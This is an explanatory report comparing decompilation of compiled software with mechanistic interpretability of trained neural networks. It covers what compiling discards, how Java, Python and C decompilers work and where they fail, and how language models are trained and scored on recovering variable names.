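# Can decompilers and AI-assisted renaming make compiled programs and trained neural networks readable?

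## What compiling discards and what a trained network never had

Decompilation is the recovery of readable, source-like code from a program that exists only in the form a computer runs. Decompilers, the tools that do this, date from the 1960s, when programmers needed them to move software from one kind of machine to another. Their main users now are security analysts, who take apart malware and look for vulnerabilities in software whose source they cannot get, and engineers who have inherited old programs without the source. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, classified 394 original studies. Of these, 117 use methods based on machine learning, mostly to guess names, tidy up a decompiler's output or translate a binary into source code in a single step.

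Since about 2020, some neural network researchers have described their work in the same terms. They treat a trained network as the program to be read, and hope to get from it something a person could follow as a programmer follows source code.

### From source code to stripped binary

Source code is text in a language such as C or Java. It holds more than the computer needs: names that mean something to colleagues, comments, a sensible division into files. A compiler translates this text into machine code, the numeric instructions that a particular family of processors carries out, and a linker joins the pieces from all the files into one executable, or binary. (Assembly code is machine code spelled out, one short line per instruction.)

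Every stage of compiling loses information, as Lacomis, Yin and colleagues explain in *DIRE* (2019). The parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the code, drops the comments. Local variables become processor registers or positions in memory, and their names are no longer needed. Loops become comparisons and jumps. Programmer-defined types survive only as distances between memory addresses. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), the decompiler turns a structure called `pnt` into two separate arrays of floating-point numbers.

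The compiler then optimises the program. It may copy the body of a short function into every place that calls it (inlining), write out the body of a loop several times to reduce jumps (unrolling), or reorder instructions so that the processor waits less. These changes make the program faster but less like what the programmer wrote. The linker removes the division into files. Compiling also discards the programmer's style. *FidelityGPT* (2025) compares a source function with its decompiled version. The programmer had picked between two values in a single expression, but the decompiled code uses a series of `if` statements, along with redundant variables and meaningless parameter names.

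Compilers can attach debugging information to a binary, including the names of functions, variables and other identifiers, types, user-defined structures, and the places where functions begin. Developers need this information to track down faults, but software companies usually remove it before release. The resulting executable is called a stripped binary.

Java, .NET and Python compilers produce bytecode, which is instructions for a virtual machine, a program that acts as a processor. Bytecode keeps more of the source than machine code does. In Sun's *The Java Virtual Machine Specification*, every compiled class has a table of constants that includes the names of classes and fields. Ananian (2003), documenting a tool that handles such files, notes that the table of local variable names is optional and typically absent unless the programmer sets debugging flags. Oracle's *The class File Format*,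 the current version of the standard, also has an optional record for the names of a method's parameters, with a zero where a parameter has no name.

| | Java bytecode | Binary with debugging information | Stripped binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | No | No | No |
| Function or method names | Yes | Yes | No, apart from calls to shared libraries |
| Local variable names | Only with debugging flags | Yes | No |
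| Declared types | For fields and methods | Yes | No |
| Loops and conditionals as written | No | No | No |

### One binary, many possible sources

Lacomis and colleagues give two short C loops. One counts with `for (i=0; i<10; i++)` and adds each `i` to `z`. The other sets `n` to 0, loops with `while (n<10)` and adds each `n` to `x`. Both compile to the same instructions, which put 0 in a memory slot, jump to a test and, as long as the slot holds 9 or less, add its value to a second slot, add 1 to the first and test again. The compiler has replaced "less than 10" with "at most 9", so even the 10 is gone.

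Compilation is a many-to-one function. If C is the compiler and b is the stripped binary, a decompiler looks for some source s such that C(s) = b. There is no limit to the number of solutions, because anyone can rename a variable or add a comment and still get the same b. Shimane and colleagues therefore conclude that decompilation does not in general recover the original source, but builds a higher-level version from whatever information is left.

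A variable's memory layout rules out most candidate types, but nothing in the binary rules out any name for a local variable. A person or language model has to infer the name from context. For example, a slot that starts at 0 and increases by 1 is probably `i`, `n` or `count`. Lacomis and colleagues rely on the fact that programmers tend to write similar code and use the same names in similar places. Such a guess may be very good, but only the original source, the ground truth, can confirm it. To obtain ground truth, researchers compile open-source programs themselves, strip the binaries and compare the recovered names with the originals.

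The decompiler prints a placeholder name such as `v1` or `sub_401000` until somebody supplies a guess. These names are ugly, but they show where information is missing. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) contrasts them with the output of language models, which tend to fill the same gaps with invented code.

### A network as numbers and a short program

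A neural network consists of ordinary code, which multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions, and a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. The code can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, without outside libraries. He writes that everything else in larger systems is "just efficiency".

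The model trains on 32,000 names, letter by letter, and then produces new ones. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the project, reports 4,192 weights. Anyone who knows Python can read the 200 lines of code, but they explain almost nothing about why one letter follows another in the output, because that depends on the weights, none of which has a name.

When the network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate values called activations. These change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares work on the weights alone, without running the network, to reading a program; methods that need activations are closer to observing a computation.

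Current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or, in Karpathy's model, a letter) as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between token positions, while per-position layers update each list separately.

Researchers look for features in the activations. A feature is a neuron, or a fixed mixture of neurons called a direction, that is supposed to represent one property of the input or output. One example is a neuron in an image network that responds to cars. *Zoom In* (2020), one of the founding articles of the field, calls features and the weights that connect them a circuit.

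### Olah's comparison

The field is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, credits it to Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI. Researchers have compared the field's work to reverse engineering almost from the start. In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah presented a network as a program listing with every definition missing, as in `is_dog = ???` and `is_wheel = ???`. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to compiled assembly instructions. They also compared a picture of what a neuron responds to with the name a reverse engineer gives a register. Olah set out the full parallel in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022).

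| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture, i.e. the short code that runs the weights |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Nobody could learn what a network does by trying all its inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the input. The same is true of an operating system, yet reverse engineers do come to understand large binaries. They can because the code is a finite description of the behaviour, much shorter than a list of inputs and outputs, and a network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour.

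To understand a compiled program or a trained network, a reader needs to know what its variables are. She can't understand `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` represent, and in a binary she must first work out which stretches of memory make up one variable. For neural networks, Olah concludes that splitting the activations into pieces that people can understand independently is arguably the central task of interpretability research.

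The analogy is already somewhat imperfect here, as Olah acknowledges. Processors handle memory in bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in one place. Some networks similarly devote a neuron to a single feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same is true of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and cites evidence that whole layers are also the wrong unit of analysis.

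Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which the activations decompose, though he admits that this is fuzzier than the alternatives. He objects that requiring a feature to be a property people can put into words would rule out, by definition, features that humans do not understand. Allowing any function of the input would make a "car and cat detector" as much a feature as a car detector. Reverse-engineering a C program is easier in this respect because a programmer declared the variables.

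The weights are also hard to interpret. Voss and colleagues mostly looked at the largest weights and did not know how much they were missing among the many small ones. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the subject, reports that helpful and harmful connections occur at every size, so a naive reading of the raw weights can miss the important circuits. Machine instructions don't have this problem because the processor's manual specifies what each one does.

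The biggest difference, though, is that somebody wrote the compiled program in a language made for people and named its parts. The compiler threw those names away, but perhaps a copy still exists. Developers design a network's training process, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, and its capabilities are learned, so there are no original names to restore. A label for a feature is a new description, which researchers can test only against what the network does. They do have one advantage over reverse engineers, which is that nobody has stripped or hidden anything. They can inspect every weight and activation, and they already have the code that runs the network.

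A trained network can have structure to find even though it never had source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) describes a one-layer transformer that he and his colleagues studied after it had learned to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network treated the numbers as angles and added them by moving around a circle. Sums that differ by 113 land at the same point on the circle, so they give the same remainder. Nobody had told the network to use trigonometry. Nanda thinks networks learn such structure because it is useful, with no incentive to make it legible. Researchers dispute whether what works for one layer also works for a large language model.

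Researchers have deliberately made some networks that do have a source. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check an interpretation of the network against the original program. The paper acknowledges that full language models will probably never be made this way.

### Legible, faithful, understood

Recovered code and descriptions of networks can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Either is legible if a person can read it easily, even if it is incorrect. Either is faithful if it behaves as the original does, whether on tested inputs or by some stricter test. Sharkey and colleagues offer a practical definition of understanding for networks that suits programs equally well. A person understands a network or program if she can use her knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary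 inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

Liu, Sun and colleagues give a tiny example in *AutoDecompiler* (2026). The original C function takes a number n and returns a list of n numbers that starts at n and goes up in steps of 2, so input 3 gives [3, 5, 7]. A language model received the decompiler's version and rewrote it with sensible names (`ptr`, `size`) and a tidy loop around this line:

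```c
ptr[i] = (i + 1) * 2 + size;
```

The code compiles and reads well, and it returns [3, 7, 9] for input 3. The line should have `i * 2` instead of `(i + 1) * 2`.

The decompiler's version was harder to read. It had variables called `v2` and `v3`, no counter, and a loop that stopped when `v2` reached `3 * a1`, where `a1` is the input, n. That condition is correct because the last number in the list is n + 2(n − 1), or 3n − 2, and the next one would be 3n. A reader who trusted the more readable version would predict 7 as the second number, when the decompiler's version correctly gives 5.

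The gap is much wider for whole programs. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), the best pairing of a decompiler with a language model produced code that recompiled for 73.8% of the binaries, but only 22.3% of these reproduced any of the original program's behaviour.

Published results can be hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found 53 metrics in about twenty recent papers on recovering source code with language models. Shimane and colleagues examined 116 machine-learning methods, 89 of which were evaluated by matching their output item by item against a reference such as the original names. Far fewer studies ran the code or asked people to judge it. Such a match is weak evidence about how the code behaves. A mismatch may also be harmless, since `n` in place of `i` counts as an error but doesn't change what the program does.

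The strictest common check on faithfulness is byte matching. The researcher recompiles the recovered code with the original compiler and requires the same machine code, apart from addresses. Code that passes does what the original does, but it may still be hard to read. Both of the counting loops above would pass, and so would a third with meaningless variable names. This check is not available for an ordinary trained network, because no compiler produced its weights from a readable program.

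## What decompilers return for Java, Python and C

Decompilers for Java, .NET and Python start with most of the names the programmer chose. A decompiler for stripped C binaries has almost none of them, and must also work out where the functions, variables and loops are.

### Java and .NET

A compiled Java program keeps the names of its classes and methods because the virtual machine needs them to match calls to methods while the program runs. An instruction that calls a method points to an entry in the class's table of constants, which gives the method's class, its name and a short code for the types of its arguments and return value. For example, `Account.withdraw:(I)Z` refers to the method `withdraw` of the class `Account`, which takes a whole number (`I`) and returns true or false (`Z`). .NET programs carry similar tables.

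Decompilers for these formats therefore start with most of the program's outline. JADX handles Android apps, Vineflower handles other Java programs, and ILSpy turns .NET files into C#. All three are free and open source. They still have to rebuild loops and conditionals from jumps, and to invent names for local variables if the developer compiled without debugging information. Vineflower numbers them, as in `var3`, while ILSpy names them by type, such as `num` for a number. Even so, a programmer can usually read the result much like a colleague's code.

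Many developers run an obfuscator before release to prevent this. It replaces names with short, meaningless ones, so `Account.withdraw` might become `a.b` in its definition and in every call, and the program runs as before. (Build tools shorten names in JavaScript for web pages in the same way.) An obfuscator has to keep some names unchanged, including those of system library methods and of methods that the operating system calls, such as `onCreate` in an Android app. These names give an analyst somewhere to start, but she has to work out from the code what `a.b` is for, as she would with a function in a stripped binary.

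### Python

Python compiles a source file to bytecode in a `.pyc` file, which keeps the names of functions, arguments and even local variables. But the bytecode has no stable specification. Each release adds language features and adds, removes or changes instructions, so maintainers of decompilers with hand-written rules have to revise those rules every year. *Python cross-version byte-code library and disassembler*, the project page of an older rule-based decompiler, warns of "numerous bugs in decompilation". Its author has found the same problem in every other decompiler for standard Python.

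*Perfect Decompilation of Python Bytecode with PyLingual* (Jee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2025) presents a decompiler that replaces many of those rules with trained language-processing models. PyLingual works in four steps.

1. A segmentation model divides the bytecode into stretches that each come from one statement. The statement `total = price * 2`, for instance, compiles to four instructions: load `price`, load 2, multiply, store in `total`.
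2. A second model translates each stretch into a line of Python.
3. Ordinary hand-written code works out the loops and conditionals and puts the lines in their places.
4. PyLingual compiles the result with the same version of Python and compares the new instructions with the original ones.

A `.pyc` file may also hold a table that links instructions to line numbers, although whoever made the file can remove or falsify it. PyLingual users can trust this table instead of the segmentation model, and can set how many alternative segmentations the program may try.

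The fourth step matters most to anyone relying on the output because, as Jee and colleagues acknowledge, the learned models can leave code incomplete or get it wrong. If all the instructions match, the developers call the result a perfect decompilation. This is the Python counterpart of byte matching, and it shows that the code is faithful, however the models produced it. A mismatch does not prove that the code is wrong, because two pieces of source can behave identically and still compile to different instructions. In the online version, a reverse engineer can review the parts that failed and correct them in an editor.

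PyLingual's developers built it for Python 3.6 to 3.12. Across four datasets of ordinary and malicious programs, they report a rate of perfect decompilation that is on average 45% better than the best existing tool's. *Beyond Source* (2026) used a far weaker test, which counted any source output as a success, whether or not it behaved like the original. By that measure, PyLingual succeeded on 204,901 of 204,904 bytecode files from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, and ran out of time on the other three.

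The developer of PyChD, a newer decompiler for Python 3.0 to 3.14, tested its rules with and without a language model. On 200 randomly generated modules that no model could have seen, the rules alone recovered every function's name and arguments but reproduced the full structure of the source for only 21% of the modules. Adding one language model call per module raised this to 86%. On 182 modules from recently released packages, the figure with the model was 82%, but only 20% passed a rough check of behaviour, which imports the module and looks for the same public functions. Nobody else appears to have repeated these measurements.

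Two of the developer's examples show how readable output can mislead. In the first, the source builds a small dictionary called `_ALIAS` from a list of pairs. The rules could not recover the expression, so the decompiler printed `_ALIAS = {}`, which is valid Python but wrongly makes the dictionary empty. The second example comes from a file in Python's standard library that has some import statements under `if False:`. Python's compiler deletes code that can never run, so the bytecode has no trace of these imports. The language model put them back anyway, and the developer concludes that it must have memorised them.

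To estimate how much memory contributes in general, the developer removed the names and text from five collections of published code and left the instructions unchanged. Structural matches fell by 1 to 13 percentage points on four of them and did not fall on the fifth, a set of simple exercises. The largest drop is weak evidence because it comes from comparing ten modules with fifteen. Memory is also not the only possible explanation for the drops, since a meaningful name can help a model work out what unfamiliar code is for.

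### Native code, stage by stage

For software in C and similar languages, security analysts have used the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays since 2007. Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, has been open source since 2019. Binary Ninja is another commercial tool, and angr is an open-source one that researchers often build on. All four print C-like text called pseudocode.

*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a review of 66 studies, traces the general design of decompilers to the 1990s, when Cristina Cifuentes organised decompilation into stages modelled on a compiler's. Shimane and colleagues found that methods without machine learning still dominate every stage up to the recovery of loops and conditionals, except the recovery of types and names.

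The short function `charge_fee` shows what information is available at each stage. It goes through a list of bank accounts and takes a fee from the first one with enough money to cover it.

```c
struct account {
    char name[16];
    int balance;
    int overdraft;
    struct account *next;
};

/* Money the customer can spend, overdraft included. */
static int available(struct account *a) {
    return a->balance + a->overdraft;
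}

/* Charge the first account that can cover the fee. */
int charge_fee(struct account *a, int fee) {
    while (a != NULL) {
        if (available(a) >= fee) {
            a->balance -= fee;
            return 1;
        }
        a = a->next;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

An optimising compiler for a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor might produce the following instructions. The labels `loop`, `none` and `found` stand for addresses.

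```
        test  rdi, rdi
        je    none
loop:   mov   eax, [rdi+16]
        mov   edx, [rdi+20]
        add   edx, eax
        cmp   edx, esi
        jge   found
        mov   rdi, [rdi+24]
        test  rdi, rdi
        jne   loop
none:   xor   eax, eax
        ret
found:  sub   eax, esi
        mov   [rdi+16], eax
        mov   eax, 1
        ret
```

At the start, the register `rdi` holds the address of the first account and `esi` holds the fee. Square brackets mean the contents of memory at the address inside them. The function `available` no longer appears because the compiler copied its single addition into the loop.

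A decompiler first disassembles the program, turning bytes into instructions and deciding where functions start. Intel instructions vary in length, so a disassembler that starts one byte too late can produce quite different instructions. Compilers also place data among the code, and some jumps, including those compiled from many `switch` statements, go to an address that the program computes as it runs. In *BIN2WRONG*, Yang and Nagy reviewed 64 publicly reported decompiler errors and found `switch` statements among the hardest structures for all the tools. The decompiler then groups the instructions into basic blocks, which always run from top to bottom, and records the jumps between blocks as a control-flow graph. The graph for `charge_fee` has five blocks.

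The next stage, lifting, translates each instruction into an intermediate language that states all its effects explicitly. Hex-Rays calls its language microcode, and Ghidra calls its own P-code. In the example, `cmp` subtracts the fee from `edx`, discards the result and sets several one-bit flags. One flag records whether the result was negative and another whether the subtraction overflowed. `jge` jumps if these two flags are equal. Lifting makes the code longer, but the later stages no longer depend on which processor the program was compiled for.

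Data-flow analysis makes it short again. The decompiler traces where each value comes from and where the program uses it. Many tools first give each assignment a fresh name, a form known as static single assignment. The `rdi` on entry and the `rdi` loaded from memory at the end of the loop then count as separate values until the analysis shows that they belong to one variable. The decompiler can now replace a register with the expression that produced it and drop any flags that nothing reads. The comparison in the loop comes down to

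[rdi + 16] + [rdi + 20] ≥ esi

which is the original condition without its names.

The decompiler infers types from how the program uses each value. `rdi` is used as an address, so it is a pointer. The values at distances 16 and 20 are four bytes long, and `jge` is for signed comparisons (the compiler would have used `jae` for unsigned ones), so both are probably of type `int`. The eight bytes at distance 24 become the next `rdi`, which suggests a linked list. The function never accesses the first 16 bytes, so its code gives no evidence that they hold a customer's name. Soni, Dutcher and colleagues (2025) tested type inference in five decompilers on optimised and unoptimised binaries, and found that certain situations repeatedly led to wrong types. According to Shimane and colleagues, type inference is the stage where conventional and learned methods are most evenly mixed.

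The last big step before printing is control-flow structuring, in which the decompiler looks for loops and conditionals in the graph. The source tests for the end of the list in one place, but the compiled code tests for it before the loop and again at the bottom, and both tests can lead to the block that returns 0. A decompiler that does not recognise this rearrangement has to copy the block or print a `goto`, a jump to a labelled line.

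*Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* aims to recover the structure the programmer wrote, including any `goto` statements, whereas earlier researchers tried to remove every `goto`. The SAILR algorithm identifies and reverses the compiler optimisations that introduce extra `goto` statements. Its developers modelled it on the GCC compiler and added it to angr. SAILR recovered structure markedly closer to the original source than earlier methods did, and it also did well on binaries from compilers other than GCC.

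### The same function after decompilation

For the stripped version of `charge_fee`, a conventional decompiler would print something like this, though details vary with the tool and its settings:

```c
long sub_401000(long a1, int a2)
{
  int v1;

  if (a1 == 0)
    goto LABEL_4;
  while (1) {
    v1 = *(int *)(a1 + 16);
    if (v1 + *(int *)(a1 + 20) >= a2)
      break;
    a1 = *(long *)(a1 + 24);
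    if (a1 == 0)
      goto LABEL_4;
  }
  *(int *)(a1 + 16) = v1 - a2;
  return 1;
LABEL_4:
  return 0;
}
```

This does what the original does. It is also much harder to read, for several separate reasons.

| In the source | In the output | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| `charge_fee`, `fee` | `sub_401000`, `a2` | Placeholder names |
| `struct account *a` | `long a1` | Wrong type: a pointer appears as a plain number |
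| `int` as the type of the result | `long` | Wrong type |
| `a->balance` | `*(int *)(a1 + 16)` | Raw offset in place of a field |
| `available(a)` | An addition inside the loop | Inlined code |
| One `while` condition | Two tests, a `break` and two `goto`s | Changed structure |
| Two comments | Nothing | Lost comments |

Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, sorted such differences into classes and used the classes to suggest remedies. The classes are useful because the defects in the table need different repairs. Replacing a placeholder name requires a good guess. Replacing the raw offsets requires a definition of the structure, and once an analyst has declared `struct account` by hand, the decompiler can print field names in every function that uses it. Removing the `goto` statements requires a better structuring algorithm. To undo the inlining,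 a decompiler would have to detect the same addition in several functions and infer that it may once have been a separate function.

A wrong type can mislead a reader more than a raw offset does. In an example from *Idioms* (2025), Hex-Rays shows an array of integers where the original code has a structure that holds a time. Arrays are common in C, so the reader has no hint that anything is missing. *FidelityGPT*, which builds on the taxonomy of Dramko and colleagues, also covers missing variables and missing code. These are even harder to spot because the output shows nothing in their place.

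Hex-Rays can recover some names without guessing. It has a library of signatures for common library functions, and if the code at an address matches one, it can print the function's real name. This helps only with code that many programs share, so `charge_fee` would remain `sub_401000`.

### What C++, Go and Rust add

Most of this research concerns C, and Abusabha and Hwang limit their review to it. Other languages compile to the same kind of machine code, but decompilers still tend to output C, in which those languages' convenience features appear as longer code.

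In C++, a program often chooses which version of a method to run by looking up its address in a table attached to the object. The short call `shape->draw()` can then appear as

```c
(*(void (**)(long))(*(long *)a1 + 8))(a1);
```

and the reader has to find the table to learn which function that is. Microsoft's compiler and GCC lay these tables out in fundamentally different ways, as Yang and Nagy point out. C++ compilers also produce separate copies of a general-purpose function for different types of data, so a reverse engineer may meet what was one function in the source several times.

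Go programs carry a table of function names for error reports, and the table usually survives stripping, so a decompiler can usually recover the names. But Go stores text as an address and a length, whereas C marks its end with a zero byte. A decompiler that looks for the zero byte may run many unrelated messages together. Go functions can also return several values at once, which C functions cannot.

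Rust stores text as Go does and copies general-purpose functions as C++ does. Its compiler also adds code that the programmer did not write, to check that an index lies within an array and to release memory, and a decompiler prints all of it. Liu, Basque and colleagues (2026) set out in *Oxidizer* to make decompiled Rust both shorter and more faithful.

Lerner (2025) takes a more general approach with ideco, a tool that applies rewrite rules to decompiled code. An analyst who works out that a messy stretch of output is a common operation in Go or Rust can write a rule for it, and others can apply that rule to their own binaries. Lerner argues that with enough rules, the tool might recover some of this code automatically, and analysts would need to learn far less about each language's internals.

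### How often conventional decompilers are wrong

The output for `charge_fee` is hard to read, but it does what the original code does. Conventional decompilers also make mistakes that change what the code does, and Yang and Nagy sort the reported ones into four groups.

The first group concerns calculations and comparisons. Ghidra, for example, swapped the two operands of one floating-point comparison instruction. A branch that should run when x is less than y would then appear to run when y is less than x. The second group concerns control flow. RetDec left out the bodies of some conditionals, Reko started some loops under the wrong condition, and angr sent some jumps to the wrong place. The third group concerns variables and values. Functions lose arguments or return values, and Ghidra has cut text strings short. The remaining errors appear only with particular compilers, settings or file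 formats. Ghidra, for instance, had trouble working out how functions pass their arguments when Microsoft's compiler had optimised a whole program at link time.

Developers mostly learn of such errors from users. Yang and Nagy searched for them automatically with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied test cases. Their fuzzer varies the source code, compiler, optimisations and executable format together, using six compilers, 5,183 optimisation options and the Linux, Windows and macOS formats. They tested seven decompilers, including Binary Ninja, angr and a version of Ghidra, but not Hex-Rays. The fuzzer found 48 new errors, and the tools' developers have confirmed 30 of them. One error led Binary Ninja's developers to redesign how it structures control flow.

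Earlier test tools had a narrower scope. DecFuzzer used only one compiler, without optimisation, and no `switch` statements. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) repairs errors as well as detecting them. It compares code symbolically, using formulas for what the code computes instead of trial inputs, and it fixed seven errors automatically.

These counts are not error rates, because a fuzzer's programs are deliberately odd and a single error may affect thousands of real binaries or hardly any. Tests of Hex-Rays from 2024 found that its output was semantically accurate only about 55% of the time, at almost every level of optimisation. That single figure should be treated with caution, since it depends on which programs the testers chose and what they accepted as equivalent. In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe decompiler evaluation as fragmented, with most of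 it based on small artificial programs or on people's ratings.

A few researchers have put correctness first. FoxDec, one of the systems that Abusabha and Hwang review, recovers the control-flow graph with the help of a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Where it cannot establish a value's exact type, it has the recovered program reinterpret the raw memory instead of guessing. The resulting C code can be recompiled but is somewhat less readable. Another system, BED, searches for source code whose compiled bytes resemble the original's. It assembles candidates from a collection of human-written code, keeps the closest matches and varies them again. This can produce accurate and fairly simple code, but only if the collection contains something suitable, and it does not scale well to varied binaries.

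### Kuna

Kuna, which appeared in July 2026, is an attempt to have language models improve a conventional decompiler. It started as a port of Ghidra to Rust and has since diverged in several features and parts of its pipeline. The models write the decompiler's own code, which then runs like any other program, whereas PyChD's model predicts the contents of each binary. Kuna's developer expects AI agents such as Codex and Claude Code to do most of the analysis and programming, with people contributing to the design.

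Agents are also the intended users. The developer says that language models increasingly operate decompilers while humans read the agents' logs, so Kuna prioritizes the quality of the text over graphical displays. An agent can switch individual features on and off, because people trying to understand a program prefer high-level code, but exploiting a flaw in it requires output closer to the machine instructions.

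A change to Kuna has to pass four sets of tests before it is accepted. The main set, inherited from Ghidra, runs 675 checks on 83 files and catches changes that break something that used to work. Passing it doesn't show that the output is right for binaries outside those files. The developer measures improvement with a separate benchmark, DecBench. The project also keeps a plain-English description of every important algorithm, so that people can audit the ideas without reading all the code the agents have written.

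## Guessing names and comments with language models

In the decompiled version of `charge_fee`, `a2` appears where the programmer wrote `fee`. An analyst might guess `amount` or `cost` from how the function uses it. Language models can make the same kind of guess for thousands of functions at once, and researchers now also use them to predict types and write comments.

### Training pairs from open-source code

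A model learns which names suit which code from many decompiled functions paired with the names their programmers chose. For DIRE, their 2019 system, Lacomis and colleagues compiled C projects from GitHub with debugging information. They decompiled each binary, stripped out the debugging information and decompiled the binary again. This gave them every function in two versions, one with the original names and one with placeholders.

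Matching the variables in the two versions is difficult because debugging information also gives the decompiler type information, which can change the code it prints, for example from a `while` loop to a `for` loop. An earlier method that used rules of thumb matched only 72.8% of variables correctly. Lacomis and colleagues instead matched variables by the addresses of the instructions that use them, which stripping does not change. In the loop that adds each `i` to `z`, instructions at four addresses use `i`, and only one of those uses `z`. The placeholder `v1` is used at the same four addresses as `i`, so it must be `i`.

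Some placeholders stand for variables that the decompiler created. For example, a decompiler commonly turns `return (x + 5);` into code that stores the sum in a new variable, `v1`, and then returns `v1`. The programmer never named that variable, so there is no original name to recover. In DIRE's data, the median function had five variables, three of them with an original name. DIRE's scores cover only variables that had an original name.

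DIRE processes the decompiled function both as a sequence of symbols and as a tree of its grammatical structure, then builds each variable name from pieces, such as `dest` and `Addr`. For a function that maps a file into memory, it matched the programmer's names `fd` and `size`, but produced `buf` where the programmer had written `ret`.

### Seen and unseen functions

DIRE reproduced 74.3% of the original names exactly, compared with 12.7% for the same group's previous method on its own test set. These scores are old, but the reason they were so high still matters for newer systems.

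Lacomis and colleagues tested DIRE on binaries that were not in its training set, but the same function could still appear in both sets because programs share a lot of code through libraries and copying. DIRE got 85.5% of the names right in functions whose whole body also occurred in the training data, and 35.3% in the others. *Len or index or count, anything but v1* (Pal, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two sets overlapped by 79.9%, so DIRE's overall score largely measured memorization.

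DIRTY, the system from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, had the same problem. Its accuracy on names was 66.4% overall but 36.9% on functions not in its training data.

Lacomis and colleagues defend the overlap as realistic because the binaries people reverse-engineer also contain well-known libraries. Pal and colleagues answer that signatures can already identify library code and name prediction is most useful for functions nobody has seen before. The lower figure is the relevant one for an analyst who wants to read the part of a malicious program that its author wrote.

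Pal and colleagues built a system called VarBERT and trained it in two stages. They first trained it to fill in hidden words and variable names in 5.2 million C functions of ordinary source code, which is easy to collect because it doesn't have to compile. They then trained it to do the same in decompiled code. Without the first stage, its accuracy on optimised binaries was 39.8% instead of 54.4%. VarBERT chooses each name from a fixed list. This prevents names like `fire_fire_fire_fire_fire_fire`, which DIRE and DIRTY often produced, but it also means VarBERT can't suggest a name outside the list.

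For a fair comparison, Pal and colleagues removed exact duplicates and retrained the older systems on part of their new dataset. The table gives the share of exact matches on unoptimised binaries.

| System | Functions divided at random | Whole binaries kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| VarBERT | 50.7% | 37.2% |
| DIRTY | 38.0% | 32.7% |
| DIRE | 35.9% | Not tested |

When functions are split at random between training and test sets, a model can learn a project's habits from one function and apply them to another in the same program. Keeping all of a binary's functions in the same set largely prevents this, and better matches the situation of an analyst with an unfamiliar program. DIRTY's scores are also too high because it gets credit for leaving `v2` as `v2` where the programmer had no such variable. Without that credit, its score falls from 38.0% to 18.6%.

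### How close is `length` to `len`?

Exact match is a harsh test. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, cite a finding that two developers independently naming the same function choose the same name only 6.9% of the time. In functions new to it, DIRE gave the name `len` to 60% of the variables originally called `len`, and `n`, `size`, `length` or `l` to another 13%. It also sometimes called a variable `cmd_code` when the original was `bytes_read`, an error that exact match counts the same as `length` for `len`.

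Character error rate gives partial credit for spelling. It is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the guess into the original, divided by the length of the original. The table applies it to four guesses for a variable `len` that holds the number of items in a list.

| Guess | Exact match | Character error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | Yes | 0% | Same |
| `length` | No | 100% | Same |
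| `count` | No | 133% | Same here |
| `index` | No | 133% | Different |

Spelling is a poor guide to meaning. `buf`, a common name for a block of memory, would have the same 100% error rate as `length`. The measure cannot separate `count` from `index` either, although the difference matters to a reader. `items[count - 1]` is the last item in the list, while `items[index - 1]` looks like the one before the current item.

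Semantic measures are meant to compare meanings. Some represent words as numbers learned from the contexts in which the words occur. These measures may place `index` close to `len`, since programmers use both in the same loops. REBENCH instead splits names into words and looks them up in a list of synonyms. Won and colleagues give the example of `get_file_name` as a guess for `extract_trim_name`, where `name` matches, `get` counts as a synonym of `extract`, and `trim` has no counterpart.

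They give this guess an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of the guess that is right, with recall, the share of the original that the guess covers. They don't deduct anything for the invented word `file`. Doing so would lower the score to 0.67, which is still high for a name that leads the reader to expect a file and leaves out trimming. A synonym list also isn't enough to establish whether `count` is right for a particular `len`, because that depends on what the variable holds.

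### Larger models and current scores

VarBERT has 45 million weights. Later systems start from much larger models that can already write code, and train them further on decompiled functions. ReSym (2024) predicts names and types for variables and for the fields of structures, then uses conventional program analysis to reconcile its guesses. GenNm (2025) also gives the model information from each function's callers and the functions it calls. If a called function has a parameter named `fee`, for instance, the value passed to that parameter is probably a fee. Both systems generate names freely instead of choosing from a list.

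REBENCH (April 2026) gives models the same test. Won and colleagues compiled 96 open-source projects for four processor families at four optimisation levels, then removed duplicates and very short functions. They trained seven openly available models, each with 13 to 15 billion weights, on the same sample of functions and tested them on 40,000 others.

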